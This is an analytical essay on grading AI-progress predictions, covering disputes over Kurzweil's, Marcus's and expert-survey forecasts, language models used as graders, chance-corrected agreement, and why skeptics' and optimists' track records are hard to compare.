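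By early March she already thought the 24-hour forecast was clearly too low. The other kind of prediction was harder to settle. One was that AI would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems that summer, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which she reviewed all ten predictions in August, begins with her admission that the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

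## The same predictions graded by other people

Readers have to take a self-graded score partly on trust unless someone else grades the same predictions. Kurzweil's predictions have had more graders than most, including Kurzweil himself. For his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he has claimed both 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147.

Stuart Armstrong, who organized *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two online forums. Of the 18 people who volunteered, nine sent in grades. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale, from "true" through "cannot decide" to "false". Of their verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, which was about a third of the verdicts, but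 giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result.

A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated 171 of the statements, usually with one person per statement. They judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong gave the two groups nearly the same instructions, so the difference probably comes from who the volunteers were. He had also graded ten randomly chosen statements himself and thought five were at least partly true.

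### Why the Kurzweil grades differ

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions where Armstrong counted 172 statements, and dividing a text differently can change the score even when graders agree on the facts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. Someone grading the passage as one prediction would have recorded only a miss. Splitting can also lower a score. If a passage makes four claims and the last three depend on the first, an error in the first counts as one miss if the passage is graded as a whole, but four if each claim is graded separately.

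This can't explain most of the gap. If all 25 extra statements were false and Kurzweil had graded the rest correctly, his 127 correct predictions would still be 74% of the 172 statements. So he and the volunteers must also have disagreed about what the statements meant or about what had happened.

Many statements used words such as "most" and "routinely". The instructions for *Assessing Kurzweil* told volunteers to interpret such words as they would have understood them in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt. Armstrong illustrated the danger of hindsight with the prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall". It now seems to describe the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it could also have meant that two institutions would decline, or that someone would film Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. His rule was that a prediction counts only if a person who believed it at the time could have profited from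 it.

Kurzweil could hardly grade that way, because he knows what he meant. One reader also thought he used "common" for anything on sale, however rare, and "typical" for anything that wouldn't surprise people. More of his statements come true under those definitions.

Some of the instructions were lenient. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told volunteers not to mark a true statement down for being trivial.

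Kurzweil and the volunteers may also have relied on different facts. He may think new technologies are more widespread than they are, and the volunteers may not have heard of the newest ones. The reader who suggested this wanted to show volunteers Kurzweil's reasons for his verdicts and see how many changed their minds. That would help show whether they had missed something, although some might change their minds only because they came to accept his reading of a word. Nobody seems to have tried this.

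### Adding up the verdicts

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, most of whom graded every statement. Only 24% of the 3,078 verdicts were true or weakly true, and half were a plain "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements. They rated all five false, and all five were about virtual reality, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", perhaps because they had different students in mind.

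The volunteers graded the predictions just as the pandemic was moving classes and meetings online. Armstrong had told them to judge the predictions against 2019 and ignore the current situation, which might not last. One reader noticed that two predictions, about remote teaching and remote meetings, had gone from false to true within months for reasons that had little to do with technology.

Luu thinks that people have read even these results too generously. The volunteers gave a plain "true" in 12% of their verdicts. Luu instead averaged the verdicts on each statement, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and only three of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true". Luu used averages because volunteers could skip statements, but Armstrong found that excluding the four who did made no real difference.

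Averaging also introduces a bias, because it makes a forecaster's clear hits and clear misses look rarer. If 28 volunteers call a statement true and six call it false, the average is 1.7, which rounds to "weakly true" although 82% of them called it true. The same happens with misses. Half of all verdicts were "false", but the average rounded to "false" for only 32 statements, or 30%.

Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7%, from four hits among 59 statements. Adding three arguable hits would have made it 7 out of 62, or 11%. The 7% is far below the volunteers' 42%, but Luu gave credit only to predictions that were true as written, and more than half of the list was for 2019. Luu's score is closer to the volunteers' 12% for that year, which is a better comparison.

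Luu's strictness shows in how he graded a prediction with two parts. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating evolution, were not, so Luu marked the prediction wrong. A reader of Armstrong's first results agreed that Kurzweil was wrong about genetic algorithms but was still impressed, because he thought people in 1999 would have dismissed the prediction. Luu was judging whether the prediction was true, while the reader was judging whether Kurzweil had seen something that others missed.

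Luu gave the programmer Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for his predictions as written, but would give him between 7 and 8 for getting the direction right. Yegge thought that readers who discussed the grades were too generous to him, so people don't always grade themselves more kindly than others do.

Luu was sometimes lenient too. Futurists often said why something would happen, and Luu gave them credit even if it happened for a different reason. Patrick Dixon, for example, wrote in 1998 that software would always have bugs because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new computers. Software still has bugs, but rarely for that reason. A grader who treats the reason as part of the prediction would mark it wrong.

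### Near misses and passages that predict nothing

Arb Research put each prediction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein into one of three groups: right, wrong, and a middle group for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle group when calculating hit rates. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous predictions and count near misses as wrong. Suppose a writer has 16 right predictions, 16 wrong ones, six near misses and two ambiguous ones. Karnofsky's method gives 16 out of 32, or 50%, and Luu's gives 16 out of 38, or 42%.

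Luu found that the three writers did much better than the futurists, even with near misses counted as misses. But Luu thought that many of the passages Arb had marked right weren't predictions. One was a series of questions, such as whether the public would lose interest in sports if computers made the results more predictable. Another said that people "may well" use the computer's power to foster creativity to the full. Luu would also have left out a passage that said pollution would become more apparent, because it only predicted that an existing trend would go a bit further.

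Removing such passages would lower the writers' scores, since Arb counted them as hits. But a grader who removes vague hits also has to remove vague misses, or he will bias the scores downward.

Readers who checked Arb's data thought some of its grades were too harsh and others too lenient. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik eight years later. One of Arb's researchers replied that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, because he was describing a frail old aunt who moves to the moon. The reader then checked the passage and agreed that the context supported that reading.

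The same reader had more success disputing the grade for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and an Air Force command post, but changed the grade to ambiguous after the reader complained. The reader would have called it a miss, so the prediction had three different verdicts from two people who both knew how aircraft are controlled today.

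### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Marcus claimed to have got all seven of his predictions for 2024 right and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka scored each from 0 to 1 and gave him 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
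| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |

Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described what had happened. This makes the grader specify what would count as a miss. But the grader also chooses the opposites, and Habryka changed one after a reader questioned it.

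Nobody disputed the prediction about hallucinations. Habryka also accepted the one about price wars, though he thought it too vague to judge properly. Another reader thought the price war prediction was wrong, because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month, as it had in 2023. Someone replied that $20 now bought a very different product. Habryka mostly sided with Marcus on moats, the advantages that protect companies from competitors, although he noted that none of the leading companies had lost its place.

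Habryka counted more than 20 GPT-4-level models from more than ten companies. He judged their level by the computing power used to train them, which he admitted was an imperfect measure of their quality. Marcus would have been right if he had written "at least 7". He conceded that his number was too low, but said there were about two such models when he made the prediction and that people were surprised he expected so many. A reader explained that people who followed chip production had expected dozens.

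The grade for the prediction about corporate adoption depends on how its wording is read. Habryka took it to mean that adoption would be modest and would last, and he gave it 0 because companies were taking up AI faster than almost any earlier technology. Marcus answered that many companies had only tried it, and that a trial isn't adoption. If Marcus meant that only a modest amount of adoption would last, nobody could grade the prediction so soon after the year ended. Habryka had also made the prediction harder to satisfy by writing its opposite as adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. That leaves a wide range in the middle, and his grade depends on how high in that range adoption was in 2024.

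In grading the prediction about profits, Habryka counted Nvidia, which was earning huge sums by selling chips to AI companies. Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition, and another of Marcus's critics agreed that Marcus had obviously meant the companies making the models. That reading doesn't make the prediction right, because, as Habryka pointed out, the leading model companies were spending more than they earned and only three of them mattered much, so there were no profits for seven to ten companies to share.

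Marcus was most annoyed about GPT-5. He said practically everybody had thought it was imminent, and that he deserved credit for saying it was not. When another reader said people in late 2023 had expected GPT-5 within a few months, Habryka didn't believe it and said even the end of 2024 would have been an aggressive guess.

A reader looked up the odds on old prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The odds of a GPT-5 release in 2023 never rose above 13%, which supports Habryka's doubt. But in January 2024 the market odds of a release before January 2025 were 76%, so the end of 2024 was not an aggressive guess. Another reader remembered that in May the median estimate was December 2024, which implies roughly even odds of a release that year. Marcus made his prediction in March, when the odds were probably between those two figures. He disagreed with most people, though "practically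 everybody" was an exaggeration.

The odds couldn't settle the grade, because Marcus's main claim was that there would be no massive advance, and he mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses. Habryka thought there had been a massive advance in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced a strong one, o3, in December 2024. Some readers thought these models were overrated. One observed that if OpenAI had called a reasoning model GPT-5, the verdict could have changed without any change in the technology, and said half credit would be reasonable.

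Half credit would raise the total to 3.75, and full credit for both GPT-5 and corporate adoption would raise it to 5.25. Habryka said that 4 wouldn't be crazy and 5 would be a serious stretch. Seven out of seven is hard to defend, since Marcus conceded that he had underestimated the number of models.

Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and said that anyone could find similar faults in almost any set of predictions. He is partly right, because people who post short predictions on social media rarely specify what would count as a miss. A reader suggested a more precise version, that nobody would release a model that larger-scale training had put as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3. That would have been fairly clearly correct, but the reader added that few people he knew would have disagreed with it, so Marcus would have had a safer hit but less credit for boldness.

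### Two gradings of one survey

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school essay. A researcher who graded the answers in February 2023 thought AI had reached ten of the milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine essay by Alexander, listed eleven. The two lists differed only on the high school essay, and both graders concluded that the experts had done well.

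The two reached this strong agreement after comparing notes. Before that, they disagreed about five milestones. Alexander thought AI could translate as well as a bilingual person, write the essay and explain its moves in a game, and the other grader did not. The other grader thought AI could transcribe speech as well as a typical person and beat the best players of the video game StarCraft, and Alexander did not. If they agreed about everything else, their totals were already close, at ten and eleven.

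Alexander conceded on transcription and translation. The other grader conceded on explaining moves, and on StarCraft after learning that the best AI had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. His two changes added one milestone to his list and removed another, so his total stayed at ten. But the experts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 because they had given those two milestones different probabilities.

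The essay alone would have raised the Brier score to 0.24, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. It mattered so much because the grader assigned it a probability of only 10%. The experts had given dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of each milestone, and for milestones that fell between two of those dates he used the lower probability. Linear interpolation between the dates would have put the essay near 40%. He acknowledged that his method was unfair to the experts.

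Alexander's essay also contains two gradings. His first table lists AI as able to transcribe speech as well as a person and to turn a video of a scene into a new one from another angle. A later table lists neither as achieved, which reduces his total from eleven to nine.

The two graders agreed throughout that AI had not mastered the video game Angry Birds. But the survey had asked experts when a leading lab could reach each milestone within a year if it chose to, and told them to ignore whether any lab would. The first grader thought nobody had mastered the game mainly because no lab had seriously tried. He counted only what companies had publicly achieved, because he couldn't observe what they could have done, and Alexander seems to have done the same. Both may therefore have marked a correct forecast wrong.

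Alexander also had a reason to doubt that the experts' good grades reflected skill. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different experts. The 2022 respondents expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but it already had in 2019. They put five other milestones four to ten years away, and ChatGPT reached them three months later. Alexander suspects that experts tend to say a medium-hard task is five to ten years away whenever someone asks. That happened to be about right in 2016. If so, two graders could agree on every milestone and still learn little about how well the experts understood AI.

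### Language models as graders

Few people will repeat Arb's eight weeks of work by hand. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether a language model could do part of it. He works at Sage, the group behind the survey that Cotra answered. He had an OpenAI model extract the technology predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov and score them on Arb's scale.

The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had found in the article, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, and Spicer thinks it didn't classify those as technology. The other two were about space, and he thinks it had merged them with similar predictions.

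With only ten predictions, the model's seven agreements with Arb are consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The list of predictions also changed each time Spicer ran the model. An older model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, and the one he chose found between 12 and 17. He reported a single run that he considered representative.

Spicer also adjusted his instructions to the model several times to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so the result partly measures how well he taught it to imitate Arb. The model had usually been harsher than Arb before these changes. Luu thinks Arb was too generous, so the changes may have made the model's scores worse. Spicer expected to reach about 90% agreement by giving the model more examples of Arb's scores, but that would show only that it had learned Arb's standards, whether or not they were good.

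A software developer had AI extract and grade every prediction on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. The system recorded the exact words of each prediction, then searched the web and gave a verdict with citations. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. To check for bias, he had two models from rival companies, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions. They agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts, and when they disagreed, Grok was more likely to grade a prediction wrong.

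He was worried about political bias, and the two models rated the same number of political predictions "right". That is reassuring, but they could have reached the same number by approving different predictions, as the two graders of the expert survey nearly did. His check also covers only the grading, so if the system recorded a joke as a forecast or missed a prediction, both models would have graded the same faulty list.

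### How much agreement comes from chance

Two graders will agree on some verdicts even if they are guessing. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "right". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

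If each model marked about half of the podcast predictions right, they would agree on half by chance, so 89% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The same agreement would mean very little for a forecaster who is almost always wrong. Two graders who each mark a random 7% of predictions right will agree on 87% of them, mostly by both marking them wrong, so 89% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.16.

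For the expert survey, if Alexander and the other grader agreed on everything they didn't argue about, their kappa was about 0.65 before they compared notes and 0.93 afterwards. The first figure better indicates how often two graders working independently would agree, though the later grades may be more accurate because both men had corrected some mistakes.

Kappa can't detect mistakes that two graders share. Two language models may have learned the same false claim from the same websites, and volunteers from one forum may all have the same idea of what counts as an impressive prediction. Luu made a similar complaint about Armstrong's volunteers, who came largely from LessWrong and the community around it. Agreement is more convincing when the graders want different answers. Habryka and Marcus disagreed about most of the list, so their agreement that the prediction about hallucinations was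 correct is better evidence than the same agreement between two of Marcus's admirers would be.

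## Why skeptics and optimists are hard to compare

Comparing two forecasters' hit rates can be misleading, even if graders agree on every verdict. Skeptics mostly predict that something won't happen by a certain date, and optimists mostly predict that something will. These two kinds of claims come true at different rates and settle at different times, so a forecaster can look good or bad just because of the kind of claim they make.

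### Claims that start with different odds

Suppose ten events each have a 20% chance of happening this year. A skeptic says none of them will happen, and an optimist says all of them will. If someone grades each statement as ten separate claims, the skeptic will score 80% on average and the optimist 20%.

The two may still believe exactly the same thing. The skeptic thinks each event has a 20% chance and rounds that down to "won't happen". The optimist also thinks each has a 20% chance, finds that worth preparing for, and says they could all be here by December. Then the compiler drops the "could". If both had given their probabilities, they would have the same expected Brier score for each event:

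$$0.2\times(0.2-1)^2 + 0.8\times(0.2-0)^2 = 0.16$$

The skeptic's advantage also depends on how the compiler splits the claims. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, the prediction "None of these ten events will happen" has an expected accuracy of 80% when scored as ten claims, but only 11% when scored as one.

If each event had an 80% chance instead, the optimist would score 80%. Optimists get this advantage when they predict that the best score on some test will rise, and skeptics get it when they predict that AGI won't arrive this year.

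People who forecast in public seem to say "yes" too readily. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that users of PredictionBook and Metaculus, two websites where people record probabilities, significantly overestimated the chance that questions would resolve positively. Those questions cover all sorts of topics, and a "yes" doesn't always mean faster AI progress. For example, a question could ask whether AI will still fail a certain test in 2027.

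Rare events make it especially hard to compare the two camps. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, 5% that an AI would outperform the world's top experts in every field, 2.5% that AI systems could survive without humans, and 0.5% that humans would irreversibly lose control of some AIs. She also wrote that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen. If none of the four happens, her Brier score on them will be about 0.003, while a skeptic who gave them all 0% will get a perfect 0. Cotra and that skeptic would probably want very different policies, but one year can hardly show which of them is right. Even if AI research had a 10% chance of being automated every year, there would be about a 35% chance of it not happening in ten years.

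### Deadlines that have not passed

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems that make forecasts, describes a time traveler from 2035 who asks you to predict whether people will find alien life before 2040. If you know that the traveler already has the answer, you can infer that it is yes, because in 2035 nobody could be sure that it was no. The paper calls this logical leakage.

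Before 2030 is over, "X will happen by the end of 2030" can usually settle only as a hit, and "X won't happen by the end of 2030" only as a miss. A prediction about a company that has since closed can be an exception. Predictions that are still unsettled when someone compiles a track record, because their date hasn't come, are called censored.

For example, suppose 100 events each have a 40% chance of happening between the start of 2026 and the end of 2030, and eight of them happen each year. An optimist said that each would happen in that time, and a skeptic said that each would not. Their hit rates depend on when and how a compiler counts:

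| How the compiler counts | Optimist's hits | Skeptic's hits |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028, settled claims only | 16 of 16 (100%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| Start of 2028, assuming the other 84 events won't happen | 16 of 100 (16%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Start of 2031, all claims | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The optimist looks perfect in the first row because the skeptic's hits can't appear until 2031. In the second row, the compiler scores the open claims early, as Brooks did with some of his own. This makes the skeptic look better than he will in the end, because 24 of those 84 events will still happen.

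Cotra's predictions for 2026 show the effect within a single forecaster's list. She said AI would probably solve the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems got perfect scores in July, which confirmed her prediction five months early. Her skeptical prediction about a publishable mathematics paper also came into doubt well before its deadline. If AI had made no progress on either task, both predictions would still have been open.

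*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured how much early settlement can distort a record. It simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events, and checked the forecasts at ten points in time. At every point except the last, when all the deadlines had passed, the events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted.

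Lehmann then looked at 2,018 Metaculus questions that had settled by August 2024. Only 35 had later deadlines, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 had settled as "yes". Including them raised the rate at which events happened relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. That error is small, but the 35 questions were under 2% of the total. In a list of AI predictions for 2030, every claim that has settled so far could be an early "yes" like these.

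Lehmann proposes leaving out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. A compiler can do this by grading forecasts in cohorts, for example by waiting until January 2031 to grade every claim about 2030. Lehmann notes that Metaculus already corrects for the problem in its public track record.

Scoring only the predictions that have come due favors claims by optimists, because short-term claims come due first and the people who make bold short-term claims about AI are mostly optimists. The economist Robin Hanson, a skeptic, has said that human-level AI is centuries away, and his readers will not live to see whether he was right. Predictions of human extinction can only ever be marked as misses, because nobody would be left to record a hit. This applies to the first half of the entrepreneur Siqi Chen's 2023 claim that within three years "you will either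 be dead or have a god as a servant".

Survival analysis can use unresolved claims without guessing how they will end. Researchers developed it for questions such as how long patients live after a treatment. Patients who are still alive when the study ends count as having survived at least until then. In the example above, each of the 84 events that have not happened by 2028 would likewise count as not having happened within two years.

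Suppose the optimist had given each event a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2030, the skeptic had given it 20%, and both had spread the chance evenly over the five years. The optimist would expect 28 events to have happened by the start of 2028, and the skeptic would expect eight. In fact 16 had happened, so the skeptic is somewhat closer so far. This comparison uses all 100 events and doesn't favor either camp.

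But the even spread is an assumption. An optimist who thinks AI will speed up its own development might expect only ten events by 2028 and 60 more by the end of 2030, so 16 would be ahead of his schedule. He needs to give a probability for each year in advance, as Lehmann also recommends, so that he can't decide this afterwards. The AI researcher Andrew Critch did something close to this in 2025, when he gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and probabilities for other years.

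Lehmann also warns that survival analysis usually deals with a population, such as patients or machine parts, while forecasts can be about unrelated events. AI forecasts, though, are often about closely related events. Many of the 16 events could have happened for the same reason, such as one unexpectedly good model, which would make them much weaker evidence than 16 separate surprises.

Unfinished dates can also influence the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, analyzed what happens if forecasters get their reward as soon as an event happens and prefer earlier rewards to later ones. Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster really gives the event, $q$ the probability that it happens early, and $r$ the extra value of an early reward. Under a Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting

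$$G = \frac{p + qr}{1 + qr}$$

If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance in total and a 20% chance of happening early, and values an early reward 50% more than a later one, her best report is 36%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in forecasting tournament data that people respond to this incentive, and concluded that forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they happen early. If the question is whether something will *not* happen, the same incentive lowers the reported probability.

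AI pundits are usually rewarded with attention rather than paid according to a scoring rule. A forecaster whose dramatic prediction comes true this year gets that attention immediately, while a skeptic who says something won't happen by the end of 2030 can't be proved right until 2031, when people may no longer care.

Researchers can at least check for overconfidence before the outcomes are known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and discussed the responses in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025). When asked how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest, readers gave ranges so narrow, and so different from each other, that at most half could be right. Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question, and thinks it affects both people who expect AGI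 soon and people who think language models will never be useful.

### Claims with no deadline

Waiting doesn't settle a claim that has no date. In late 2024, people argued about whether scaling (improving AI by training it with more data and computing power) was "hitting a wall". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that "there is no wall". Neither side had said what would count as a wall or when it should appear, so each can keep citing the models that support its view without having to concede.

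AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes how that argument led to the survey that Cotra answered, which asked dated questions. By the end of 2025, the best scores had risen from 55% to about 81% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to about 41% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems. These gains are strong evidence against the claim that AI progress in general had hit a wall. But a skeptic could reply that he had only meant progress from scaling, and that much of the gain came from models trained to reason. That might be fair, but nobody can tell whether he meant this in 2024 unless he wrote it down then.

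Carlini observes that people in both camps avoid claims that could be proven wrong. Some skeptics say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Some optimists say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but not that an AI will pass Berkeley's qualifying exam for PhD students.

An undated claim that is clear enough to settle can usually settle only one way. "AI will cure a disease someday" can be confirmed but never refuted, and the reverse is true of "AI will never cure a disease." Counting such claims therefore favors optimists, as does counting dated claims before their deadlines. But skeptics' correct dated claims can be counted once the deadline passes, and undated claims have no deadline.

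Some statements combine dated and undated claims. In 2023 the writer Brian Chau said that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down" and gave AGI a less than 5% chance of arriving by 2043. A compiler can grade the second claim in 2043, or earlier if AGI arrives, but "close to slowing down" could describe almost any year. When asked whether the AI bubble would burst in 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet said that what cannot go on forever "eventually stops". A compiler who records this as a prediction for 2026 gives Chollet a deadline he didn't clearly accept.

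### One belief counted many times

In November 2023, Musk said AI able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's or discover new physics was less than three years away. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In 2025 he said AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". These statements mostly express one belief, that AI will surpass people very soon, though someone compiling a track record could count them as three predictions.

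Skeptics can also make several predictions from one belief. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about which of a set of difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus also predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of that year, and he was right. But a skeptic who expects to win a bet about 2027 would naturally expect little progress in 2025. A similar prediction for 2026 would probably be another hit from the same belief.

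Repeating a prediction every year usually improves a skeptic's track record more than an optimist's. Suppose AI reaches some milestone in 2032, and every January from 2026 on, an optimist says "this year" and a skeptic says "not this year". By the end of 2032, the skeptic will have been right six times out of seven (86%) and the optimist once (14%).

The yearly score also does not show how far off each of them was. If each had been asked in 2026 to name one date, the optimist might have said 2029 and the skeptic 2060. The milestone came in 2032, so the optimist would have been off by three years and the skeptic by 28. A skeptic who had expected it in 2033 would also have scored 86%. Grading each person's first prediction about the milestone, or scoring the probabilities they gave to each year as one forecast, would show the difference.

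### Different samples, opposite verdicts

Two people can reach opposite conclusions about whether skeptics or optimists did better over the same period, depending on which predictions they collect. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series on the forum LessWrong, grades 12 predictions about 2025. It marks Marcus's prediction about the tasks in his bet as correct, one other as partly correct, and the remaining ten as false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated what AI would do. For example, one person predicted that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%.

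The compiler calls the list a convenience sample and prefers specific claims about the near future. The compiler also warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the next year or so are more likely to expect impressive AI. Some grades are harsh on people who expressed uncertainty. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems. None did, so the compiler marked his prediction false, even though predictions made at 60% should be wrong 40% of the time.

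Readers raised the selection problem in comments on an earlier list, *2023 in AI predictions*. One asked why it contained mostly predictions that AGI would come soon, when many people were predicting the opposite. The compiler answered that slow progress had seemed like the default assumption, so predictions of it didn't stand out. Another commenter pointed out that some distinguished experts gave less than a 1% chance of AGI by 2027, and that if it did arrive by then, they would be badly wrong too.

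The compiler then added several skeptical predictions, including Ted Sanders's estimate that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely, and AI researcher Andrew Ng's calculation that AI had a one in ten million chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years. These made the list more balanced, but nobody can grade them as correct for decades. Readers will therefore see the optimists' failures long before any of these skeptics' successes, though they would see the skeptics' failures sooner if AGI came early.

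Todd reached the opposite conclusion, but he looked mostly at benchmark scores and revenue, while many of the predictions in *2025 in AI predictions* were about dramatic events, such as AGI or the replacement of half of all white-collar jobs. Both conclusions can be true, because AI could improve faster than most forecasters expected and still fall short of nearly all the most dramatic public claims.

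The same forecasters can look too skeptical or too optimistic depending on which topics are counted. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament about AI from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no evidence of bias towards faster or slower progress. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on AI. They would therefore look too skeptical to someone who counted only the benchmark questions, and too optimistic to someone who counted only the questions on computing power and papers.

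Prieto warned against reading too much into this. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The biggest misses on computing came from a temporary rise in chip prices, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT came out or shortly after. When a Metaculus employee asked whether the bias on benchmarks might be due to chance, Prieto said he was about 80% confident it was real but thought forecasters had probably learned from it.

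Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 participants, including Cotra. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were roughly right, apart from one cybersecurity test on which AI did much better than they expected. Like Cotra, they greatly underestimated the revenue of AI companies, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Revenue was a bigger surprise than benchmarks in 2025, contrary to an earlier stereotype that benchmarks improve surprisingly fast while practical use disappoints.

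The survey also allows a rare direct comparison, because everyone could answer the same questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, compared people who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 with people who expected this later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, from about −6 to 2, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

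The two groups did about equally well, but neither contained many real skeptics. AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and social media, and 90% of them expected such machines by 2040. The questions may also have missed what the camps disagree about. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AI will take decades to transform the economy, because high scores may not mean AI is useful. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, as someone who argues for much longer timelines.

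Forecasters who expect fast progress did well individually. Three AI Futures Project staff, including Kokotajlo, placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. However, the project named only staff who had agreed to publish their names with their forecasts. Each of the three did worst on a question where he had expected AI to improve faster than it did.

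### How each camp can defend its record

Critics say that skeptics get easy hits by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. Skeptics can reply that Musk and other well-known optimists chose the questions by announcing that dramatic things were about to happen, and so are responsible for how easy the questions were.

This is a good reply when many people expected the event. Marcus's prediction that there would be no GPT-5 in 2024 went against the betting odds in January of that year, so it was more impressive than it looks now. The reply is weaker when the skeptic was disagreeing with only a few people. Half of the participants in the survey above expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030, but that doesn't mean many expected it in 2025. A skeptic who said "no AGI in 2025" was probably agreeing with most optimists.

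Skeptics can also rightly say that lists of predictions leave out much of their success, because most people who correctly doubted an optimist's forecast never said so in public. The same lists also leave out optimists who privately expected progress that skeptics had ruled out.

Critics argue that optimists' records look good because their hits come in first. The optimists' best reply is that an early hit is still evidence. If a skeptic gave an event a 5% chance by 2030 and it happened in 2026, nothing in the next four years can undo that mistake. They could add that fast progress would make events arrive early. A compiler who followed Lehmann's remedy and ignored such events until 2031 would be discarding useful information in the meantime. The reply is right about that event, but a fair comparison also has to count the events that optimists expected by now and that haven't happened.

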